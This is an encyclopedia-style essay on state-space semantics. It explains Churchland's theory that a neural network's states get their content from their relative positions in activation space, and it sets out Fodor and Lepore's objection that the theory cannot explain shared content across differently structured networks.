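# State-Space Semantics and Shared Features Across Neural Networks

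## Activation spaces, mental content and the question of sameness

State-space semantics is a theory of how the internal states of a neural network, whether a brain or a computer model, get their meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed it from the 1980s on. On this theory, a state's meaning depends on its position relative to the network's other states in a mathematical space with one dimension for each unit. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that networks with different structures have different spaces, so the theory provides no way to tell when states in two networks mean the same thing. The debate began over brains and toy models. Engineers and neuroscientists also want to know whether two networks represent the world alike, and they have since run many experiments on the question. Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether large AI models are converging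 on a single representation of the world.

### Units, layers and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, with weighted connections from one layer to the next. The input layer receives numbers that encode, for example, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the later layers multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and a constant of its own (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve to produce its activation. The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In backpropagation, a common training method, a program gives the network examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and changes each weight slightly according to how much that weight contributed to the error.

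The philosophical interest lies in the hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, trained many small networks to test Churchland's ideas. One of them learned to sort surfaces into five colours from their reflectance spectra (how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength), and it had a single hidden layer of three units. If a red surface produced activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in such a layer (illustrative figures, not Townsend's), those numbers would be the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. This space is called the layer's activation space. It has one dimension per unit, and each state of the layer is a point in it. A layer of 256 units has a 256-dimensional space, which can't be drawn but follows the same arithmetic.

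Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two points. One subtracts the coordinates pair by pair, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

If an orange surface produces the point (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), its distance from red is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0), or about 0.14. A blue surface at (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) lies about 1.07 from red, more than seven times as far. In Townsend's five-colour network, the points formed clusters in roughly this way, with a separate region for each colour.

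### What a content is

Whether a point in the red region means "red" is a question about its content, which is what a state represents or is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes content as "what is said, asserted, thought, believed, desired, hoped for". The belief that it is raining and the hope that it is raining are different states with the same content.

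A state with content can also be wrong, which distinguishes content from correlation. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well. Thoughts also keep their content when they are wrong. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog in bad light has a thought about a dog, though a fox caused it. A theory of content has to explain why the content is *dog* and not *dog or fox*.

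The content of a network's outermost layers is easy to explain. A designer decides that the third output unit stands for "blue", much as people have settled that "%" stands for percent. No such convention covers the hidden layer, whose patterns, as Townsend points out, come from training. If those patterns have content, something other than a designer's decision must give it to them.

The answers fall into two broad families, which Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) call external grounding and the conceptual web in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. On the grounding view, the concept of a dog gets its content from its causal connection with dogs, while on the web view it gets it from its relations to other concepts, such as cats, loyalty and domestic animals. State-space semantics belongs to the second family because it assigns content to a state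 by its position among other states. The two views can be combined, and Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that each strengthens the other.

### Why a theory of content has to deal with sameness

Goldstone and Rogosky imagine two people, Joan and John, who both think about mushrooms. John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan believes that they grow from spores. John's concept of a mushroom seems less well informed than Joan's, but this comparison makes sense only if the two concepts correspond. If they were different concepts, John would not be mistaken about the thing Joan has in mind, and they would be talking about different things.

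The same need arises wherever people use the notion of content. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, list four things a theory of meaning should do. It should state the conditions under which sentences and thoughts are true. It should show how the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts, so that "brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat". It should identify what a good translation preserves. And it should support explanations of action by belief and desire: if someone is thirsty and believes a glass of water is on the table, then, other things being equal, they will reach for it. An explanation of this last kind seems to apply to many people because they can have the same belief.

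How much sameness psychology needs is debatable. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, points out that some laws refer to contents without specifying any. One such law is that, for any action and any goal, anyone who wants the goal and believes the action is required for it will try to perform the action. This law could hold even if no two people ever had exactly the same goal. But the goal a person wants must be the same goal that figures in that person's belief, so the law still requires sameness within each person, though not between people. It therefore does not help with the case of Joan and John, which involves two people.

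### Two networks with one task

Artificial networks make the difficulty concrete because researchers can inspect their internals. Suppose two networks with the same layout are trained on the same colours until they perform equally well. Their starting weights were random, and usually the order of the training examples was too, so their final weights can differ widely, as Townsend notes. Comparing the networks weight by weight therefore reveals little, and it is impossible if they differ in size.

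Comparing networks unit by unit runs into a related problem. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) give the standard reason in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, which is that the hidden units in an ordinary layer are interchangeable. If the first unit of the three-unit layer is moved to last place with its incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, but its response to the red surface changes from (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.9). Comparing the coordinates in order would put these two responses to the same red 0.88 apart, six times the distance between red and orange. Three units can be ordered in six ways, while the number of possible orders for 256 units has 507 digits. The random start determines which order a given training run ends up with.

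*Convergent Learning* (2015) asked whether the shuffling could be undone by reordering one network's units to match another's one-to-one. Early results for language models were modest. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of units consistently responded to the same inputs across copies. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five such models, still describes it as an open question whether independently trained models develop similar internal structures.

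Distances between activation patterns look more promising. Reordering a network's units doesn't change them, so red and orange stay 0.14 apart and red and blue stay 1.07 apart. Neuroscientists use the same fact to compare animals whose neurons can't be matched one to one. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* states that the table of distances among activity patterns "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons", and researchers can compare one brain's table with that of another brain or a model.

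The task does not fix the distances either. If we add to the three-unit layer a fourth unit that copies the first, and halve the outgoing weights of both, the output stays the same for every possible input. But the layer's space now has four dimensions, and red lies 0.17 from orange and 1.33 from blue. The order of the distances is unchanged here, but that is not guaranteed. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study such changes systematically in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* and show that networks can compute the same function while their internal geometries have almost nothing in common. Even when they trained networks with only two hidden units on XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on, they got six distinct solutions from random starts.

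So equal performance does not settle what two networks have in common inside. The notion of content was supposed to support the idea that a network's internal states represent something, and that what they represent helps to explain what the network does. We would give up that idea if we said that only performance matters, and that two networks which sort colours equally well share whatever content is worth having.

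### Holism, and truths of meaning

Philosophers faced the same problem with people long before anyone compared networks. Semantic holism is the view that the content of each of a thinker's states depends on the contents of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* uses an example to show how quickly this dependence spreads through a whole language. If what a person means by "squirrel" depends on the inferences that person draws with the word, then it depends on the link to "animal", which is linked to "koala", which is linked to "Australia". Taken strictly, holism implies that two people who disagree about anything differ in everything they mean.

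Oddly, holism makes it hard to see how anyone could change their mind. Block considers someone who accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. For the holist, the rejection changes what the sentence means because it changes which inferences the sentence supports. What the person now denies is therefore different from what they used to believe. Disagreement and translation become hard to explain for similar reasons.

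The same problem arises for a network whose states get their content from their position relative to all its other states. Training the network on a new category can shift the points for the old ones. If every shift in position counts as a change of content, then learning to recognise turquoise could change what the network's response to red means.

One way to stop the spread is to say that only some connections fix meaning. The traditional way to select them is to distinguish analytic truths, which hold because of what their words mean, from synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of the first and "Pediatricians are rich" as an example of the second. Two people could then disagree about what pediatricians earn and still share the concept,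 since only the link to "doctor" is part of its meaning. But the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in the middle of the twentieth century that no clear distinction of this kind exists, and many philosophers came to agree. Without it, there seems to be no principled way to say that a few connections fix meaning without saying that all of them do.

Block objects that it is a fallacy to conclude that all inferences fix meaning because we can't say exactly which ones do. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. He still thinks the argument has some force, because anyone who holds that some inferences fix meaning and others don't needs to explain which do. Atomists reject the argument at an earlier step by denying that connections among thoughts fix content at all. Fodor defended a causal version of atomism.

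### The very same content, or a similar one

The other solution is to replace content identity (having exactly the same content) with content similarity (having contents that are alike to some degree). Perhaps Joan and John never have exactly the same concept of a mushroom, and it is enough that their concepts are alike. Similarity is a much more appealing standard for networks, because no one expects two trained networks to match exactly, while degrees of resemblance are easy to find.

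If Joan's content is identical with John's, and John's with Mary's, then Joan's is identical with Mary's. The same does not follow for similarity, because small differences add up. Things are also similar only in particular respects, as dogs are like cats in being furry pets but unlike them in most of their habits. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity of content is not enough for a theory of meaning, which has to account for truth and explain behaviour. Lying comatose on one's deathbed is much like being dead, but it does not make "Nixon is dead" true. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however closely it resembles one, so an explanation that put a merely similar content into the desire or belief would get the behaviour wrong.

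These examples count against loose similarity more than against similarity as such. In the deathbed and fake diamond cases, people care about the difference itself, and a defender can answer that two concepts may be close enough for a given purpose even if they are never identical. The defender then needs a way to measure similarity. The obvious measure counts shared beliefs, so that our concepts of George Washington are alike because we believe most of the same things about him. But Fodor, in a passage that Goldstone and Rogosky quote, asks whether those beliefs are literally shared. If they are, the theory relies on identity of content after all, and if they are only similar, it explains similarity in terms of similarity. Block, who favours a graded notion of meaning, concedes that nobody had made specific proposals about its dimensions.

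Distances between activation points seem to let us compare two networks without first deciding what any state means, because we can compute them from the activations alone. But matching distances may not show that the networks share content. A network that sorts colours and one that sorts musical tones might happen to arrange their points in the same pattern, and few people would conclude that the second network represents colours.

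Neuroscience and machine learning have no agreed account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike, even when meaning is left aside. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* lists this among the unanswered questions and describes a literature with too many competing measures. Two networks might share units that respond to the same thing, a pattern of distances between states, or only the neighbours that each state has. There might also be a rule that turns the states of one into states the other can use. Networks can agree in one of these respects and differ in the rest. Measurement can show what two networks have in common, but measurement alone may not decide whether what they share is a content.

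## Churchland's proposal: meaning as position in a face-recognition network

In *Functionalism at Forty*, Churchland points out that no two people have the same arrangement of synaptic connections, so a shared concept can't depend on identical wiring. He argues that living in a common world gives people activation spaces with a similar structure. He takes that structure to be a conceptual framework, and a single concept to be a region within it.

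Churchland most often explained the idea with a network that recognises faces. Fleming and Cottrell (1990), in *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction*, built it to test whether a network that compresses photographs would, without further help, pick out features useful for recognising the people in them.

### How the face recogniser worked

The input layer had 4,096 units in a 64-by-64 grid, and each unit received the brightness of one pixel of a grey photograph. The output layer had eight units. According to Townsend, five of them represented a binary number that served as a person's name, one stood for "male", one for "female", and one showed whether the picture contained a face at all. Five on-off units have 32 combinations, more than enough for the 11 people in the training set. The set consisted of 64 photographs of those people and 13 pictures without a face.

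The better-supported figure for the size of the hidden layer is 80 units, which is the number Churchland gives. Townsend gives 256 in one passage, but he used 80 when he built his own networks to match Churchland's example.

Fleming and Cottrell trained the network in two stages. Its hidden layer took shape in the first, before they introduced any labels, though Churchland describes the network as having learned its internal categories by being taught to tell faces apart. In that first stage, the network learned to reproduce each picture at its output. Because 4,096 brightness values had to pass through a much smaller hidden layer, it could succeed only by exploiting regularities in the pictures. In *EMPATH*, a follow-up, Cottrell and Metcalfe call this learning unsupervised, since the only "right answer" is the picture itself. The method came from Cottrell's *Learning Internal Representations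 from Gray-Scale Images*, where it compressed images almost as efficiently as the best techniques then known.

In the second stage, Fleming and Cottrell fed the hidden units' activations into a further network with a single layer, and trained that layer to give the face, name and sex of each picture. Gender was therefore one of the outputs they had assigned, and the network did not discover it as a category by itself. But the labels trained only the connections that read the hidden layer. An output unit of this kind switches from "no" to "yes" where its weighted sum crosses a threshold:

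w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₀h₈₀ + b = 0

Here h₁ to h₈₀ are the hidden activations, w₁ to w₈₀ are the weights, and b is the unit's bias. With two hidden units the equation describes a straight line, with three a flat plane, and with eighty a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in eighty dimensions. Points on one side count as male and points on the other as not male.

Townsend reports that the network classified every training picture correctly. This is weak evidence, because with only 77 training pictures the output layer could have learned even random labels. A straight line can split the three corners of a triangle into any two groups, and a hyperplane in eighty dimensions can do the same for 81 points unless they are specially aligned.

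The results on new pictures are more informative. The network correctly named the person in 98 per cent of new photographs of the 11 people. In new pictures of strangers and scenes, it always distinguished faces from other things. It identified the strangers' sex correctly about 80 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time if men and women were equally common. So the compressed code carried information about sex that extended to new people, though much less reliably than information about whether there was a face.

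### Regions and prototype points

Churchland describes the hidden layer's space as a hierarchy of regions. The first division separates faces from everything else. The second divides the face region into male and female regions, each containing small "hot spots" for the individuals in the training set. He draws the arrangement as a cube and calls the drawing a cartoon.

The layout reflects how the categories are related. The points for Mary, Janet and Liz all lie inside the female region, since all three are female. The male and female regions don't overlap, since nobody in the training set belongs to both. Distances also reflect similarity, so faces that resemble Mary's produce points near hers, and those of masculine-looking women and feminine-looking men produce points close to the boundary between the sexes.

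Within each region Churchland picks out a prototype point, which is the average of the activation points that the network produces for one category. If a category has n examples with activation points x₁ to xₙ, its prototype point is

p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Suppose, with invented figures, that a layer has only two hidden units and that three women's faces produce the points (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.8). The female prototype point is their average, (0.2, 0.8). If the male prototype point is (0.8, 0.4), the midpoint between the two is (0.5, 0.6), about 0.36 from each. On Churchland's account, this midpoint represents a face of ambiguous sex. In eighty dimensions, countless points are equally far from both prototypes, and they can represent ambiguous faces that look quite unlike one another.

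The prototypes are averages, but the boundary between male and female depends on the weights into the output units, and training does not guarantee that this boundary runs exactly halfway between the two prototypes. A face could lie slightly nearer the female prototype and still be classified as male. We would then assign the same state one content based on its distances to the prototypes and another based on the network's output.

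For Churchland, having a concept means being able to represent many different cases as points in one region of activation space. The whole region and the distances within it matter, so he does not identify the concept with its prototype point. A network may never receive a perfectly typical example of any category, so its activations may never land exactly on a prototype. The prototype is a convenient marker for where the region lies, and when he compares two networks he usually compares the positions of these markers.

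### From labelled axes to relative position

Churchland's theory changed when he moved from one meaning of "position" to another. In the earlier version, each axis of the space stands for a property, and a state's content is the combination of its values on the axes. Leitl (1997), in *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*, reposted an early passage that gives the idea in general form: a situation with n variables corresponds to one point in n-dimensional space, and a nervous system could realise that point with n fibres firing at n different rates.

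Colour was the leading example in Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). Each axis of the colour space coded for a range of wavelengths, and a colour was a position relative to those axes. According to *Brainwork*, McCauley's 1993 review of the book, Churchland identified the experience of seeing red with the pattern of activation that picks out red's place in the brain's colour space. On this view, orange looks more like red than blue does because its place is closer to red's. Churchland treated faces in the same way in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). One axis of a face space might stand for the width of the nose and another for the distance between the eyes, and a face would be a list of such measurements.

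Labelled axes let anyone who knows the labels read off what a point represents, but they were a bad fit for the face recogniser itself. Researchers worked out which picture would excite a given hidden unit most and got blurred images of whole faces. No unit was devoted to noses or eyes. Cottrell called such units "holons", meaning that each responds to the entire object. In the follow-up network, which had 40 hidden units and learned from 160 photographs of 20 students, the pixel pattern that a single unit responded to looked like random noise.

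Cottrell and Metcalfe found recognisable structure only when they looked at all the hidden units together. They recorded the hidden activations for all 160 photographs and calculated the directions in the space along which the activations varied most. When they fed these directions into the second half of the compression network, which turns hidden activations into pictures, it produced face-like images. Such a direction usually runs diagonally across the axes of many units, so the network did not store one nameable property per unit.

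Fodor and Lepore had also objected to the reliance on axes, asking how two networks with different axes could ever share a content. In 1998 Churchland adopted the later version of the theory, on which a state's content depends only on where it lies relative to the network's other meaningful states. He also proposed a way to measure how similar two arrangements of states are. On the later version, the axes don't need labels, and reordering a layer's units changes no contents because it changes no distances. Two layers can be compared even if they have different numbers of units.

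This version makes the theory a form of semantic holism, a drawback Churchland openly accepts. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, describes the theory as "at once holistic, prototype-based, and neurally reductionist", where the last term means that it explains meaning by facts about neurons. Churchland calls it "a minor marvel" that people ever understand each other, given that everyone's picture of the world is slightly different. He offers similar contents in place of identical ones. In *Neurosemantics*, an essay in his 2007 collection *Neurophilosophy at Work*, he later argued that sameness of meaning doesn't depend on what in the outside world causes a state either.

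### What Churchland wanted to explain

Part of the theory's appeal was that it offered an explanation of why people find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. A definition has trouble explaining this, because a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does. In an activation space, typicality depends on distance from the prototype, with typical members near it and atypical ones towards the edge of the category's region.

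In a related pattern, people judge two items from the same category to be more alike than two items on either side of a boundary, even when the physical differences are equal. In Churchland's explanation, a network with random weights turns evenly spaced inputs into fairly evenly spaced hidden-layer points. Training the network to tell two categories apart pulls the points for each category together and leaves a gap between the two clusters. He makes the argument with a schematic drawing. The face recogniser is a poor illustration of it because Fleming and Cottrell never trained its hidden layer on categories.

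Churchland's face-recognition network illustrates how learned knowledge can fill in missing information. In one test he describes, the network received a photograph of Mary with a grey bar across her eyes, hiding a fifth of the picture. It still identified her, and decompressing its hidden activations produced a picture of a complete face, with eyes much like Mary's own. The weights encoded the general fact that faces have eyes, along with some information about hers.

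Churchland also wanted to explain how anyone learns a concept without a definition. A child who learns to recognise socks has to tell them from shoes, slippers, mittens and tea cosies. No single measurement is enough, so the child has to combine many clues that are each unreliable alone. A network can learn to combine such clues through gradual changes to many weights. This account conflicts with John Locke and David Hume's view that people build complex concepts out of simple ones. Children can recognise faces well before they can recognise noses or eyes, and Churchland takes this as evidence that people often learn the supposedly simple concepts later than the complex ones. But this evidence is about the order in which children learn to recognise things. A defender of Locke and Hume could reply that a child's visual system uses simpler features long before the child can sort objects by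 them.

### Points in a space and words in the head

The main rival theory is the language of thought, which Fodor defended. On this view, we think by manipulating internal symbols that resemble words and combine according to a grammar. As a causal atomist, Fodor held that a thinker's beliefs play no part in fixing what a basic symbol means, so someone could have the concept of a dog even if nearly all their beliefs about dogs were false. Churchland, by contrast, held that a thinker's beliefs about dogs are part of the concept.

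Stein (2014), in *The View from Vector Space*, places the language of thought among views that treat the content of a mental state as its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. A belief that Joshua is reclining on a brown couch has clear truth conditions, but it is harder to put into a sentence what an expression of distaste looks like. Stein thinks activation spaces represent this kind of content better, because they can capture fine differences between faces and link them directly to emotion and movement. McCauley adds that the approach extends to infants and animals, which recognise things and learn without sentences.

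Sentences have their own advantage in that the same words can be combined to mean different things, as in "Mary admires Liz" and "Liz admires Mary". The face recogniser handles one picture at a time and has nothing that corresponds to this difference. Its success therefore supports Churchland's account of recognition much more than it supports a general theory of thought.

Fodor and Lepore also remarked that the idea of a semantic space is older than connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as "good" and "bad", and used the ratings to place the words in a space. *EMPATH* relies on a later example, in which the psychologist James Russell used people's judgements of similarity to arrange emotion words on a plane whose axes are pleasure and arousal.

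Churchland adds a mechanism to this tradition. The positions in his spaces are physical states of a network, set by training, and they help cause what the network does next. In his theory, the positions must also supply the content themselves, because nothing inside the network understands anything beforehand. Osgood's and Russell's spaces could summarise meanings without explaining where meaning comes from, because their subjects already understood the words they were judging.

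## Fodor and Lepore's objection: without shared dimensions, no shared content

Fodor and Lepore first made their objection in their book *Holism* (1992), when Churchland still described concepts by their positions along labelled axes. The two sides traded replies in 1993 and again in a 1996 collection, *The Churchlands and Their Critics*. Fodor and Lepore returned to the dispute in 1999.

### The argument in steps

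Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote the central passage of the book before giving their own answer, which is to compare the distances between states and ignore the dimensions. The passage amounts to this argument:

1. Two people's concepts are alike in content only if they occupy similar positions in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
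3. Each dimension stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, so two dimensions are the same only if they mean the same.
4. Therefore two people's concepts are alike only if the dimensions of their spaces have the same meanings.
5. The theory has no account of what makes two dimensions the same in meaning.
6. Therefore the theory presupposes sameness of meaning and does not explain it.

Churchland hoped to rely on similarity of meaning without needing identity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore replied that "this is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again", because he needs the dimensions to have the same meanings before he can call anything else similar in meaning.

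The argument depends heavily on step 5, because steps 1 to 4 do not refute the theory by themselves. Two surveyors can compare positions on their maps only if both mean the same by "north", but they can check this with a compass, without using the maps. If the meanings of the dimensions could be settled in a similarly independent way, the theory would still explain many contents in terms of a few.

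Laakso and Cottrell take Fodor and Lepore's objection to be that nobody could ever determine whether two spaces contain similar relations. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, thinks this makes the objection sound too much like a measurement problem. He quotes a 1996 passage in which Fodor and Lepore allow that two identical networks would share their contents, but object that "this sufficient condition isn't robust; it will never be satisfied in practice". The passage is about webs of belief, and Calvo Garzon applies it to Churchland's networks. Better measurement wouldn't make two brains identical, but a theory that didn't require identical networks might avoid the objection.

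### Which properties count as dimensions

A theory that places concepts in a space needs a principle for deciding which properties are the dimensions and which are located along them. Typical apples are red, so one could locate the concept of an apple in a space of colours. But the best example of red may be the red of an apple, so one could also locate red in a space of fruits. Fodor and Lepore ask what, if anything, makes the first choice right. The same question arose for theories that built meanings out of definitions, because one can define "mother" in terms of "parent" or "parent" in terms of "mother".

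The choice of dimensions affects what the theory predicts. If we replace the width of the nose with the body weight of the face's owner, nearness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike. The number of dimensions also matters, because the theory describes how concepts relate to the dimensions but not how the dimensions relate to one another. Each added dimension therefore leaves more unexplained. In the extreme case, each concept has its own dimension, and we learn only that the concept of a dog scores high on the dimension for being a dog.

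A trained network has one dimension per hidden unit, and training determines what each unit responds to. But the units of the face recogniser responded to whole faces, so we still have to choose whether to classify faces by their noses or noses by their faces.

Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland was untroubled because he believed, deep down, that only sensory properties could be dimensions. On that view, apples belong in the space of colours, because redness is a sensory property and being an apple isn't. The view would also give a test for when two spaces are the same. *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, a Portuguese survey of the dispute, reports that Fodor and Lepore pointed out in 1996 that two organisms would share a space if their sense organs were identical in every detail.

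This requires accepting empiricism about concepts, the view that people build all their concepts out of sensory ones. A network could combine sensory properties statistically, which is more flexible than a definition that requires each property to be present or absent. Even so, empiricism has to account for concepts far removed from the senses. One of the survey's examples places George W. Bush and Nelson Mandela close together on the dimension of being a president. Nobody sees or hears that property directly, so an empiricist would have to construct it from shapes, colours and sounds.

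According to the survey, Churchland conceded in 1998 that his earlier formulation might have implied a form of empiricism. He also accepted that this would ruin the theory, because people's neurons differ in number and in what activates them. Prinz, who is less pessimistic than either side, argues that empiricism is more workable than it looks and might allow state-space semantics to survive the objections, although he thinks it raises further worries.

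### What gives a dimension its meaning

Giving apples a high score on redness in effect treats the inference from "apple" to "red" as part of the concept of an apple, so the meaning of "apple" depends on the meaning of "red". The meaning of "red" then can't depend on its link with "apple", or the explanation would be circular. Placing redness in a further space leaves the dimensions of that space to be explained.

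As Fodor and Lepore understood Churchland, he eventually answered that causal links with the world give the dimensions their content. On this view, a dimension means redness because red things activate it. Fodor and Lepore did not object to this, but they asked why only dimensions should get their content this way. If red things can give one representation its meaning, dogs can do the same for the concept of a dog, and the concept's position in a space is no longer needed to explain its meaning. The resulting view is the causal atomism that Fodor defended.

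Churchland could try to separate the two cases, but they differ only in degree. Signals from the eye reach a colour detector fairly directly, whereas a bark, a lead or a distant shape can each make someone think of a dog, depending on what the person has learned. Errors occur in both cases. A white wall under red light can activate the redness detector, much as a fox in bad light can make someone think of a dog. A causal theory has to explain both errors, and if it can do so for redness, it is hard to see why it must fail for dogs.

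Another option is to stipulate that the dimensions stand only for quantities that a physiologist could measure, in the stimulus or in the nerves. Fodor and Lepore considered this in 1996, in a passage that *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica* quotes. They replied that the result would not be a semantics, because a semantics classifies mental states by their content, not their causes.

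Churchland's later version of the theory, from 1998, denies step 1 of the argument, because two concepts no longer have to lie in the same space to be alike. But in a passage that Calvo Garzon quotes, Churchland makes content depend on a state's causal relations to stable features of the environment as well as on its relative position. That brings back the question about dogs, since causal links now help to fix the content of every state. He later dropped external causes in *Neurosemantics*, which avoided the question but meant that the internal pattern alone had to fix content.

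### Nebraska and Guadalajara

Suppose that John believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while Joan has never heard of Guadalajara, but their concepts of Nebraska are otherwise the same. John's state space then has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara that Joan's lacks. Fodor and Lepore give this example with themselves and the reader in place of John and Joan.

An invented example shows why this is awkward. Suppose Joan's space has two dimensions, flatness and winter cold, with Nebraska at (0.9, 0.7). John's space adds a third, nearness to Guadalajara, and his Nebraska is at (0.9, 0.7, 0.4). The usual distance formula subtracts coordinates pair by pair, but Joan has no coordinate to pair with John's third. If we drop his third coordinate, the two concepts are 0 apart. If we give Joan a 0, they are 0.4 apart, but this credits her with believing that Nebraska is as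 far from Guadalajara as a place can be, when she has no belief about it. If we give her a neutral 0.5, they are 0.1 apart.

The geometry gives no reason to prefer any one of these answers. Dropping the coordinate seems the most natural, but it amounts to ruling that the distance to Guadalajara is not part of what "Nebraska" means to John. Making such rulings in a principled way would require the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which Churchland, like Quine, rejects.

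John's belief about Guadalajara is collateral information, a belief on which people differ even though they seem to share the concept involved. A vet knows far more about dogs than most people do, and so would have many more dimensions for them. But Fodor and Lepore pointed out in 1996 that even if two people's spaces had the same dimensions, their different beliefs about dogs would probably put the concept in quite different places. A notion of meaning that people can share has to exclude such differences, and the theory needs some way to decide which ones to exclude.

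People can also attach different importance to the same dimension. One person thinks that philosophers should be well read and that it hardly matters for engineers, and another thinks the reverse. We could allow for this by multiplying each squared difference by a weight:

d(a, b) = √[w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)²]

But the two people have different weights, and the formula takes only one set. Their concepts of an engineer may look close under the first person's weights and far apart under the second's.

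How serious this problem is depends on how much people's beliefs differ. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) replies to Fodor and Lepore that holism has such problems in principle but can avoid them in practice. That is plausible for Nebraska, since John and Joan presumably agree on almost everything else about it. The vet is a harder case. Counting every belief equally would make "dogs are animals" no more important than "the dog next door is called Rex", and giving some beliefs more weight requires a reason.

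Churchland's later version, which relies on relative position, removes part of the difficulty, because we can list the distances between Joan's concepts and the distances between John's without matching any coordinates. But the two lists still don't match. John's includes the distance between his concepts of Nebraska and Guadalajara, and Joan has no concept of Guadalajara. She now lacks a point rather than a dimension, and we again have to decide whether leaving it out is harmless.

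Calvo Garzon argues that the problem also affects concepts that both people have. He imagines a dog breeder and someone who has met very few dogs but has learned to tell them from other things just as well. Their concepts of a dog may lie in quite different positions relative to their other concepts. He suggests comparing networks that learn to add two numbers, each between 0.0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 possible pairs. A network can learn the task from five well-spread pairs, such as (0, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), but a network trained mostly on pairs with sums between 0.2 and 0.4 needs more examples. Calvo Garzon expects the distances inside the two networks to correlate poorly even if both end up adding correctly, but he reports no experiment that tests this. He reports that Churchland, Laakso and Cottrell acknowledged that their replies had not dealt with collateral information.

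### Whether similarity could do the work of identity

Fodor and Lepore argue that even a sound measure of similarity would fall short at each of the four tasks they set for a theory of meaning.

On the usual account, "Nixon is dead" is true if the person the name stands for has the property that "is dead" stands for. In their deathbed example, Fodor and Lepore guess that a similarity theory would assign "is dead" a range of properties that resemble being dead, including being in a coma. Requiring only rough truth doesn't help, because "dogs are cats" isn't even roughly true, although dogs are similar to cats.

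A defender can reject the range of properties and say that Joan's word "dead" stands for one definite property, John's stands for a slightly different one, and similarity is only a relation between the two. Both speakers' sentences then have exact truth conditions. But the defender still has to explain how a position in a space determines which property a word stands for, and a similar question arises for states that aren't sentences. The face recogniser makes a mistake when it classifies a man as female. Its hidden state may lie close to the female prototype, but that alone doesn't explain why the classification is wrong. Truth is therefore a problem for any similarity theory on which states can be right or wrong.

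Fodor and Lepore state the requirement of composition as the principle that whatever is part of an expression's meaning is also part of the meaning of any longer expression containing it. They then weaken "is part of the meaning" to "is similar to part of the meaning" throughout, and hold that the resulting principle is false. In their example, "cat" resembles part of "the leopard is on the mat" because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of the leopard sentence resembles part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage" because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" resembles nothing in the explosion sentence.

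This example doesn't count against the weakened principle, which concerns an expression inside a longer one. The explosion sentence doesn't contain the leopard sentence, so the example shows only that resemblance doesn't carry over from one link of a chain to the next. The weakened principle follows from the original one. If "cat" resembles part of the meaning of "leopard", and that part remains in "the leopard is on the mat", then "cat" resembles part of the meaning of the whole sentence. A similarity theorist can hold that each speaker's words contribute exactly the same thing every time, and that only the comparison between speakers is approximate. In any case, composition matters only to a theory of thoughts that have parts, and the face recogniser has no such thoughts.

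Fodor and Lepore conclude that the problem of composition also arises for translation, even though similarity seems well suited to it because a good translation is often only close. A language has infinitely many sentences, but a theory of translation has to be finite, so it must list pairs of words, such as "chat" and "cat", and give rules for translating the sentences built from them. The worry is fair, and here the defender can't answer it by appealing to a single speaker.

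Nearly equivalent words do not guarantee nearly equivalent sentences. Suppose "tall" begins at 180 centimetres in one language and at 181 in another, so the two words agree about nearly everyone. If three players on a team measure 170, 180 and 200 centimetres, "the shortest tall player" refers to the 180-centimetre player in the first language and the 200-centimetre player in the second. Most sentences are less sensitive to small differences in word meaning, and translators manage despite them. Like the problem of composition, this problem affects only a theory of sentences or of thoughts structured like sentences.

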